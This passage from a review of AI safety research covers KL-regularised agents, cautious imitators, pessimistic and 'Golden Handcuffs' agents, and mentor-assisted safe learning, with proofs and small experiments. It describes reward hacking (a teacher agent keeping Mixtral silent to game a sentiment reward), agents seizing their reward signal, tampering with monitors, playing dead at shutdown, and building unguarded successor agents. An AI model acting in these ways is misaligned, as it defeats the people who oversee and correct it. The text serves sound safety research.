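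Experiments with language models show a similar difficulty. *ARMOR* (2026) describes training a mathematics model until just before its performance began to decline, then continuing with a KL penalty for departing from that best version. Ordinary penalties did not keep training both stable and improving, and an extreme penalty discouraged all changes, useful or not.

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with this penalty, but some developers have since dropped it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale projects that successfully train reasoning models without it. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not correct the reward.

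### Why closeness to an imitation is weaker

Since an agent can't compute a human mentor's policy, developers train an imitation on records of human behaviour and measure the agent's KL divergence from the imitation. Cohen and colleagues mainly argue that an agent can stay close to the imitation while departing completely from the human.

Suppose a surgeon never makes a certain cut, but the imitation has seen too few operations to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitation still scores well by the usual measure, the divergence from the surgeon to the imitation, which is −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the surgeon. If the agent were allowed a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitation, it could make the cut every time. Training the imitation doesn't solve this, because the training objective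 penalises it heavily for leaving out something the surgeon does but only lightly for including something the surgeon never does.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem persists even for an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computable model of the mentor and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of the model's program in bits.

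Any of these models can be altered by adding an instruction to its program to stop imitating and pursue reward once event E has happened. If E has never happened, the original and altered models have made identical predictions, so the mentor's past behaviour is equally good evidence for both. The altered model has a lower weight only because its program is longer. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the altered models together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's belief. When E happens, the agent can therefore switch to nearly optimal pursuit of reward while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

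The extra bits have to describe the event, the reward function and how close to optimal the agent should get, with a constant number more for the search procedure. If all this took 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats of divergence over the rest of the agent's life. An agent allowed an average of 0.02 nats per step could accumulate that much unused divergence by imitating the mentor for about 3,500 steps, and then wait for a suitable event.

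More data hardly helps, because events that have never happened become harder to describe only very slowly as the records grow. For example, "the step count reaches one billion" is a short description of something unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

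The theorem shows that a nearly optimal policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something harmful. Cohen and colleagues think this is likely for very capable agents, which might seize control of their own reward signal. Real imitators are also far from Solomonoff induction, so experiments are needed to test whether the same mechanism operates in them.

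### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Mixtral also served as the default policy for the teacher, since it imitates the people who wrote its training text.

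A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. The agent either found a high-reward strategy that made the penalty negligible, or never learned because the penalty was too strong. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL allowance for each conversation, and gradually raised the allowance during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less than the others.

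With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student soon goes silent when the teacher does, and each empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not reliably keep the conversation silent, but it used nearly all of its allowance trying and had moderate success.

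Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher was better.

| Comparison | Less restricted teacher judged better | More restricted teacher judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 82.3% |

With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the default does in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, though they didn't measure how often real teachers do this. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the imitation of them, as the theory predicts.

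When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total allowance for divergence, the average divergence per token halved. But the share of empty lines stayed about the same with an allowance of 10 nats and rose with 20. Developers who monitor only the average per token could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour, so Cohen and colleagues advise them to monitor the total.

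The experiment used one base model, six successful training runs and a deliberately crude reward, and the worst outcome was rudeness. It supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitation into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general, because silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns.

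### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The 2025 paper's remedy is to measure divergence from a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks the mentor to act with the remaining probability. For example, three models of a driver might make the following predictions.

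| | Brake | Steer | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Cautious imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The cautious imitator asks for help with the remaining 20%. An ordinary imitator that averaged the three models would give acceleration a probability of 3.3%, so an agent with an allowance of 3.4 nats could make acceleration certain. No finite allowance would let an agent do this with the cautious imitator.

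To decide which models of the mentor are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight, which combines a model's prior weight with how well it fits the evidence. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, that probability is at least 99%.

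As long as the true model stays in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the mentor is to take an action, so a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

This removes the gap between the mentor and the imitation, but making a rare event likely still adds little to the KL divergence. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of accelerating into a crowd and the imitator estimates this correctly, the agent can make it certain with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The remedy also makes the agent less independent, because when the plausible models disagree strongly, there may be no policy close enough to the imitator, and the agent then has to ask for help. Nobody has found a practical way to compute the imitator.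 Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several neural networks, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, since the networks might all leave out the same possibility.

The imitator is more strongly protected when it acts by itself, without a reward to maximise. At a step where it asks for help with probability θ, the imitator itself takes any given action with at most the mentor's probability, and the mentor may also take that action after a request. The action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the mentor. These factors multiply over a run. If the values of θ add up to 5, no event becomes more than e^5, or about 150, times as likely as under the mentor, provided that the true model stays in the set and the environment reacts the same way whoever chooses the action.

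Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a more general bound that doesn't require knowing this sum, but it is very loose. For a run of 100 steps with two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, it is informative only about events whose probability under the mentor is below about 10^(−920).

They also prove that the sum of θ³ over an infinite run has a finite expected value, so requests become rarer but may never stop. In a simulated example, the mentor recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the pattern of recommendations is clearly wrong. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the mentor. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run (1.5% of steps), and no client left. If every model starts with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ in this example is about 2 × 10^50, which is far too high to be a useful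 estimate of the number of requests in practice.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the imitator, described a case in which the imitator would need to make many requests. If there are N equally likely models and each wrong one errs at a different decision, the imitator has to ask N times. Michael Cohen agreed that this could happen in theory but considered it "preposterous" in the real world, where a single observation usually contradicts a large share of the wrong models.

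### Traps that the mentor might enter

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that delegative reinforcement learning already asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. Her theorem assumes an advisor that never enters a trap. Cohen asked what would happen if the advisor had a one-in-a-billion chance of entering some trap, and Kosoy confirmed that the theorem would then not limit the agent's chance of entering it. She added that the proof extends easily to an advisor whose chance of taking an unsafe action is small enough compared with its chance of taking an optimal one.

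Cohen still objected that the designer would have to know those probabilities in advance. He wanted a limit on how many times more likely the trap becomes when the agent replaces the advisor, which his imitator provides. Kosoy replied that her agent needs stronger assumptions because it has to earn nearly the highest possible reward even though the advisor does not, while the imitator only has to copy its mentor. The imitator protects better against rare traps but forgoes all the reward that its mentor would miss.

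### When a penalty is enough

A KL penalty works well when people can repair the worst outcome and the agent can improve by doing something the default already does, but more often. If a chatbot's default gives a clear answer one time in ten, making every answer clear requires a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats from the default. An occasional odd reply from the chatbot does no lasting damage.

For catastrophes, the limit on divergence from the default has to be so strict that almost no improvement is possible. To keep the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000, as a quantilizer with q = 1% does, a designer can allow only 0.00036 nats of KL divergence over the entire run. That is enough to raise the probability of a single action from 50% to 51.3% one time. A quantilizer gives much better protection for the same loss of reward, but only if it can sample whole plans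 from the default itself. If a quantilizer with q = 1% samples from an imitation that gives a forbidden action a 1% probability, it may take that action every time.

Any such limit also restricts unusual methods that are harmless. In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. Another commenter replied that an agent able to judge what is rewarding in a new situation could probably also judge what is normal there. This would help with new situations, but the limit would still restrict brilliant chess moves, because an ordinary player would rarely make them.

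A designer therefore needs an explicit switch when a rare action could be catastrophic and the agent has to do much better than its default. The mentor's action then replaces the agent's at the dangerous moment, so nobody has to estimate the mentor's probabilities, and the agent can't offset a large departure there by staying close to the mentor at other steps. The switch still has to detect the danger in time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a switch instead of a KL penalty. Its agent maximises expected reward at almost every step and hands control to a mentor when the reward it expects falls too low. This lets Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent avoids simple unsafe actions its mentors would never take.

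## Can an agent avoid catastrophes that nobody has described?

SAILR's designer has to list the unsafe states, and SOOPER's has to supply a measure of cost, so neither method protects against a disaster that the designer overlooked or could not define. Two theoretical agents avoid this limitation by leaving anything unprecedented to a mentor. The pessimistic agent, from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), plans for the worst world it considers plausible. The Golden Handcuffs agent, by Ebtekar and Cohen, takes into account a huge loss that it has never experienced. Proofs show that neither agent will be the first to cause a catastrophe, even one that nobody has described, but the harder the catastrophe is to describe, the longer the mentor has to stay in control.

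### Weighing many world-models

Both agents are Bayesian, meaning they spread their belief over many world-models. A world-model gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, based on the agent's latest action and everything that happened before it. Each model starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one gives a door a 90% chance of opening while the other gives it 30%. If the door opens, their weights become 75% and 25%.

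This kind of agent doesn't need resets or a guarantee that it can recover from mistakes. The true environment must be among its models, but those can include every computable environment.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the models to a committee whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. Suppose that nine of ten members see no risk in an action and the tenth puts the risk of harm at 50%. The average is 5%, but if the tenth member is right, the true risk is 50%. The committee's highest estimate is never below the true risk. But if the agent always uses it, one member who overestimates the risk can block a harmless action, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing which members' estimates to consider.

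### Planning for the worst plausible model

The pessimistic agent selects world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. For each plan, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and it chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest. A plan's value is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that a steady reward of 0.6 per step has a value of 0.6.

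For example, a delivery robot might have three models of an unfamiliar shortcut.

| World-model | Share of belief | Value of the shortcut | Value of the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the shortcut is clear | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: the whole building is busy | 36% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C: the shortcut ends in a lift shaft | 4% | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that averaged the models would take the shortcut, which has an expected value of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the usual route. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 would also take it, because models A and B cover 96% of its belief and the shortcut is worth at least 0.8 in both. With β = 0.97, the agent must also consider C. The shortcut's worst case is then 0, so the agent takes the usual route, whose worst case is 0.5. If the shortcut is safe, this caution lowers the agent's value by 0.3.

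A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it relies on its mentor to explore. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the robot's worst-case value is 0.5, the sampled mentor would achieve 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The robot then has a 15% chance of deferring. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

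Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is at least the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring approaches zero. For a proof by contradiction, suppose the mentor's policy were clearly better at infinitely many steps. The agent would keep deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row, and its top models would learn to predict correctly what happens under the mentor over longer and longer stretches. Any advantage within such a stretch would raise the worst-case value of the mentor's policy, and the agent would then adopt that policy itself. Any remaining advantage would lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it negligible.

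The theorem does not specify how long this takes. Like strong asymptotic optimality, it covers only the agent's performance from its current situation onward, so protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

### Why the agent leaves new events to the mentor

In this theorem, an event is any condition on the history that a program could check within a set limit on computing time, though nobody has to write the program. Cohen's forum post of the same title (michaelcohen, 2020) gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." Under the theorem, with high probability, an event that has not yet happened will never happen unless the mentor takes the action that causes it.

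Suppose the robot's reward function ignores injuries, and let E be the event that the robot injures a bystander. The proof compares the true environment, μ, with a model, μ_E, that is identical to μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. This model is false, because the real robot would go on earning rewards after an injury, but nothing observed before E is evidence against it.

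Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor. If μ_E starts with c times the weight of μ, the ratio stays at c. If the prior depends on program length, as in Solomonoff induction, and the test for E takes 20 bits, c is 2^−20, or about one in a million.

Misleading evidence can reduce the weight of the true model, μ, but rarely by much. If μ starts with weight w, the probability that its weight ever falls to w/k is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this by analogy with a share that nobody can profit from on average. The probability that its price ever reaches k times what a buyer paid is at most 1/k, because otherwise the buyer could expect to profit by planning to sell at that price.

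The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. So if μ_E alone has more weight than that, the agent must include it. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses another plan if one has a positive worst case, and otherwise it defers. Either way, it does not cause E itself. Therefore

probability that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β)/(c × w).

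With c = 2^−20 and w = 0.01, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10^−10. The agent must then plan for the worst case among models that cover 99.99999999% of its belief. The table shows how quickly the requirement tightens.

| Bits needed to test for E | Largest 1 − β for a 1% failure chance, with w = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−7 |
| 20 | 10^−10 |
| 50 | 10^−19 |
| 100 | 10^−34 |

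A prior weight of 0.01 would be very high for a complex environment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the designer can raise the weight by letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the evidence eliminates many wrong models. It is harder to do anything about c, because a designer who can't describe the catastrophe doesn't know c and has to guess how long a description to allow for.

The theorem covers actions that cause E immediately. Cohen's post notes that taking an action that eventually causes E is itself an event, so the theorem also applies to it. But recognising such an action may take a longer program or more computing time than recognising E, in which case the agent needs a higher β or a larger set of models.

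### A mentor who flips coins

The agent's behaviour does not always become indistinguishable from its mentor's as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter give a counterexample in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The mentor's value is therefore always 0.75. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is.

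This is because the agent's value must approach at least 0.75 at every moment. If the agent alternated between heads and tails, its value just before each tails would be only 0.7487 (with γ = 0.99), because the smaller reward would come first. So the agent has to choose heads more often than tails. The proof guarantees a share of only about 50.07% in this case, but an observer who watches long enough will become 99% sure that the choices are biased. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that sure.

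When the observer becomes sure, that counts as an event. It happens with probability 1, but if β is high enough, the agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Both theorems can hold only if the mentor usually makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, after the agent's earlier choices have built up nearly all the evidence. The safety theorem therefore limits which policy takes the final step towards an event, but does not prevent the agent from taking most of the earlier steps.

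### Uncertainty about what the reward measures

Pessimism may also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. One model predicts that the reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, and another that it depends only on which keys someone presses. Both models make the same predictions as long as the operator types honestly. A purely Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent that includes both models would predict that, in the worst case, taking over the keyboard would dissatisfy the operator and lead to a low reward, so it would keep doing the task.

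Bengio and colleagues analyse a similar pair of theories, one about actual harm and the other about harm that a monitoring system records. As long as the monitor works, no evidence favours either theory, so more data doesn't solve the problem. But a cautious agent can keep both theories in its plausible set. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the monitor as harmful, the agent can avoid even the first act of tampering.

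Cohen and Hutter present their version only as an informal argument. According to Cohen's post, the argument probably needs much less pessimism than the safety theorem requires. This seems plausible, because "the operator is satisfied" is a natural explanation of the rewards and should have far more weight than a contrived model like μ_E. If other catastrophes also lead to low reward under natural models, a moderately pessimistic agent could avoid them too, but without the theorem's guarantee.

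### A small test of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested the trade-off on a bandit with ten actions. One of 1,024 hidden patterns determined the average reward of each action, and the bandit exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps. A guardrail blocked an action if any model in a set of plausible models estimated its risk to be above a limit. The guardrail selected these models with the same rule as the cautious imitator, which keeps more models when α is smaller.

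When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged the models' predictions. The theorem behind the cautious guardrail applies only when α is close to 0, because being 99% confident that the guardrail never underestimates the risk requires an α of about one in 100,000, as it did for the imitator.

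Even a guardrail given the true pattern allowed many explosions when the limit on risk was 10% per action, since taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion. The test had no mentor, so an episode ended if the guardrail blocked every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit the losses from this excessive caution.

### Golden Handcuffs

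The term "golden handcuffs" refers to pay so good that an employee will not risk changing jobs. The golden handcuffs agent receives true rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L per step. After a long period of good rewards, a new strategy risks a large loss for a small gain under that prior.

This agent maximises expected reward over all its models, including those that predict the loss, whereas the pessimistic agent plans for the worst case. If it assigns probability p to losing L at every step from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The mentor takes over for one step whenever that value falls to −1 or below, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1), or 0.2% when L = 999.

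The mentor also acts in periods that start at random times, so that the agent can learn from a better strategy. A new period begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. At step one billion, the chance is 1 in 1,000, and the period lasts about 345 steps if γ = 0.99. The periods have to grow longer because a mentor's strategy may yield reward only at the end. If there are several mentors, the agent picks one at random, with fixed probabilities.

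Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε) over T steps, for any small positive ε. Regret is the sum of squared shortfalls in value, each measured from the agent's current situation. This improves on the pessimistic agent, which has no guaranteed rate of learning. But the constants are so large that with L = 999, γ = 0.99, a single mentor and a prior weight of 2^−100 on the true environment, the bound becomes informative only after about 2 × 10^25 steps.

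### Why something new lowers the expected reward

The safety proof uses a universal prior, which weights every computable world-model by the length of its program. For any model that fits the history so far, the prior also includes a companion model that adds an alarm program, which reads the history as it grows. When the alarm program halts, the companion model changes the reward to −L forever. Until then, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them.

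Suppose E is about to happen for the first time, and the shortest program that can test for E has K(E) bits. An alarm program based on this test halts exactly when E happens. The companion models with this alarm then hold a share of the agent's belief that is at least a constant fraction of 2^(−K(E)). If L is large enough, this share lowers the expected value to −1. The agent can foresee this when it considers the action that would cause E. If every available action has a value of −1 or below, a mentor acts. Otherwise the agent chooses an action with a higher value, which can't be one that causes E.

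The theorem therefore guarantees that the optimising policy never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

where C is a constant that does not depend on E. Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one has no failure probability and does not depend on the prior weight of the true environment. The pessimistic agent relies on a single false companion to the true model. Here, every model that fits the evidence has such a companion, so their combined share does not depend on how much weight the true model has.

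The protection doesn't end abruptly once a mentor has caused E. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the optimising policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences of E.

### How much the handcuffs cost

Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of steps at which the agent defers for safety. If the true environment has prior weight w, the bound is

(L/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/w).

With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^−100, this is about 6.9 million steps, or eight days for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. The random mentor periods take much longer. Their total length over the first T steps is at most T^(2/3) × ln T/(4(1 − γ)), which gives the following upper limits.

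| Total steps | Time at ten decisions a second | Largest share spent in random mentor periods |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 3 years | 52% |
| 10^10 | 32 years | 27% |
| 10^11 | 320 years | 14% |
| 10^12 | 3,200 years | 7% |

The real share over the first billion steps is closer to a third, because the bound doesn't account for the fact that periods cannot overlap. A human mentor would still be in control for about one year in three.

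Setting L = 999 also provides almost no protection. Since 999 is less than 2^10, the theorem covers only events for which K(E) + C is below 10 bits, which is barely more than one character of text. Each extra bit in the description of the catastrophe doubles both the L that the theorem requires and the bound on safety deferrals.

This bound is an upper limit, but the safety theorem implies that the agent won't defer much less in practice, because reaching a particular step is also an unprecedented event. For example, the millionth step happens only once, and "the step count is one million" is a short description. If L is large enough to cover every event that can be described in at most 100 bits, the optimising policy cannot act at any step whose number can be described within that limit. Describing a step number t takes at most about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits, plus a constant. The table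 shows the consequences when every constant is left out.

| Longest description covered | Feared loss L | Steps before the optimising policy can first act | Time at ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^6 | 6,500 | 11 minutes |
| 30 bits | 10^9 | 2.4 million | 3 days |
| 40 bits | 10^12 | 1.2 billion | 4 years |
| 50 bits | 10^15 | 700 billion | 2,300 years |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 10^26 | Far longer than the age of the universe |

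The constants could shift these figures considerably, but each extra bit would still nearly double the delay. A program that recognises an injured bystander in camera images surely needs more than 100 bits. The same argument applies to the pessimistic agent if its prior also favours short programs. For each step, there is a model in which all reward ends at that step. If β is close enough to 1 to cover complicated catastrophes, the agent will include those models too.

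Both papers' results on deferral still hold, because they describe what happens eventually. For any practical length of time, though, an agent that provably avoids a realistic catastrophe would do nothing but defer. Cohen had already acknowledged in the post that the pessimistic agent might not be useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah described this as a general difficulty for methods that don't know which outcomes people value, because they have to rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

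The most promising response is to use less pessimism than the theorems require and rely on natural world-models to predict low reward after a disaster. The formal guarantee would then cover only very simple events, and only experiments can show how well this approach works.

### Comparing the two agents

| | Pessimistic agent | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Best worst case over models covering a share β of belief | Highest expected reward, with a possible loss of −L |
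| Mentor acts | More often when the mentor might do better, and always when the worst case is 0 | When the expected value is −1 or below, and in random periods |
| Guarantee on reward | At least the mentor's value in the limit | Regret of order T^(2/3+ε) against the best mentor |
| Guarantee on a new event E | The agent is first to cause it with probability at most (1 − β)/(c × w) | The optimising policy is never first to cause it if L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C) |

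The Golden Handcuffs agent is simpler, has stronger theorems, and can learn from several mentors. But the pessimistic agent's set of models need not include every computable environment. The designer can restrict this set to programs that run within a time limit, which makes the agent computable to any desired accuracy. The Golden Handcuffs agent, as defined, is not computable at all.

Even the computable version is far too slow to use. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm examines every possible future up to a horizon. Suppose each step has only four possible combinations of action, observation and reward. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, and the algorithm must examine about 10^276 futures.

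Researchers have proposed approximations that need less computation. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post by Cohen, suggests training an adversary to learn a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still explaining past data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this model, where it can try new actions without real consequences. *Learning to Be Cautious* uses several neural networks to represent uncertainty about reward, and its agents learned cautious behaviour in small tasks, including a simulated driving task that required planning several steps ahead. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a project, with Cohen as research mentor, that combined a safe mentor with pessimism about unknown situations and produced an agent that learned safely. The theorems don't apply to any of these approximations,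 because a neural network may give no weight to the one model that would have predicted the disaster.

### Good surprises, inherited states and successors

Neither agent can tell a good unprecedented event from a bad one. If no mentor has ever cured a certain disease, "the disease is cured" is as new as any catastrophe, so the agent leaves it to the mentor, who may not know how to cure it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors if formal methods can verify that they are safe. In a later post, Cohen suggests making the agent pessimistic only about particular questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. That would sacrifice less reward, but someone would again have to name the danger in advance. Cohen also argues that an overly pessimistic agent at least fails gracefully, by doing too little. This is true only where inaction is harmless, and it was not harmless when robotaxis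 stopped at dark traffic signals.

The mentor also has to act in situations it did not create, like the cautious driver who took over at 25 m/s and could not stop in time. Neither theorem rules out that crash, because the agent did not take the final action. The theorems can rule it out if they also cover an earlier and simpler event, such as the car first exceeding the driver's usual 10 m/s. But then the agent can't drive faster than its mentor on an empty road either.

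Nor do the theorems limit the mentor's own risk of causing E, which adds up over billions of steps.

The agent may also try to influence whether a mentor takes over. The Golden Handcuffs agent plans as if it would never yield control, so it has no direct reason to resist a takeover. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with an agent that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. If that agent learns that its operator would scrap it for ignoring the button, it may play dead when someone presses the button. Playing dead could reduce its reward, so it may try to persuade people or gain power to avoid that. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because its expected reward triggers the takeover, rather than a person pressing a button, but they have not proved this.

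Finally, the agent might build another agent that lacks the safeguard. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the new one. The safety theorem would rule this out if launching such a program were a simple unprecedented event. But if the mentor regularly launches programs, launching one more is not unprecedented, and a test that tells the dangerous program from ordinary ones may be too long for any practical L to cover.

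## How much help must an agent ask for before it can act alone?

The Golden Handcuffs agent defers for so long because its prior allows for almost any world. Plaut and colleagues make the narrower assumption that the mentor's action in one state is also fairly safe in similar states. An agent that can measure similarity then needs to ask only when a state is unfamiliar, apart from a few random checks. In theory, its requests become rare and it stays almost as safe as its mentor. How soon requests become rare depends mainly on how many numbers describe a state. With ten numbers, the agent may need help on about half the steps in a run of a million.

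### Multiplying the chances of survival

In this model, the agent observes a state at each step and may ask the mentor what to do there. The agent's chance of survival is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. The agent never observes these chances, because in real life people can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

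Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's when both face the same states. As the run length T grows, the agent should ask the mentor for help on a shrinking share of the steps, and its total regret should approach zero.

The usual goal of sublinear regret would be too weak. An agent that makes 1,000 errors in a million steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, is on average only 0.001 percentage points less safe per step than a perfect mentor. If its errors grow as √T, it is a success by the standard theory. But its chance of surviving all million steps is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%.

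An agent could make one error with a 1% risk, or 1,000 errors with a 0.001% risk each, and still have a 99% chance of survival. The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues propose limits both the number of errors and the risk of each one. They prove that the gap between the agent's and the mentor's overall chances of survival is never larger than the sum of the gaps at each step, as long as the agent is never safer than the mentor at any step. The overall gap therefore approaches zero if the number of errors times the risk per error does.

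### Why a few requests are not enough

An agent that asks for help only a few times is not guaranteed to be safe, even if its mentor always knows the safe action. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a problem in which each state is a random point on a line of length 1. An opponent divides the line into equal sections and flips a coin for each one to decide which of two actions is safe there. The safe action carries no risk, while the risk of the other action rises steadily from zero at the edges of the section towards the middle. When the agent asks about one section, it learns nothing about the others.

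Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests in a million steps and the opponent creates 2,000 sections. The agent makes no request in at least half of the sections, and about 500,000 steps fall in them. It can only guess there, so it is wrong about 250,000 times. If the risk from a wrong action rises at a rate of 1 per unit of distance from the section's nearest edge, it reaches 1 in 4,000 in the middle of a section and averages 1 in 8,000. The agent's chance of survival is about e^(−31), or practically zero, while the mentor's is 100%.

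If the opponent always creates twice as many sections as the agent makes requests, the chance of survival depends only on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

| Requests in a million steps | Share of steps | Agent's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Practically 0 |

As the share falls towards zero, so does the chance of survival. The theorem applies to every algorithm, even one that is given all the states in advance, along with how quickly the risk can rise.

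The opponent needs more sections than the agent can ask about, so 500 would be too few. But with a million, the risk within each section would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues use a number of sections that grows faster than the number of requests but more slowly than the number of steps.

### Two assumptions that make the problem solvable

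The opponent succeeds because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern of coin flips. The first assumption rules this out by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that a standard learner could master. One common measure of how hard a class is to learn is the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. Another is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner by choosing each state in response to the learner's earlier guesses.

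For example, the class might contain every rule of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance". Its VC dimension is 1, because no such rule brakes at 30 metres but not at 20. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always pick a distance in the middle of the range still in doubt.

The main theorem covers a class with finite Littlestone dimension, whatever the states are. It also covers a class with finite VC dimension if the states are somewhat random, meaning that no group of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. A smaller σ gives an opponent more control over the states.

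The second assumption is local generalisation. Let p(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in state x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two states x and y,

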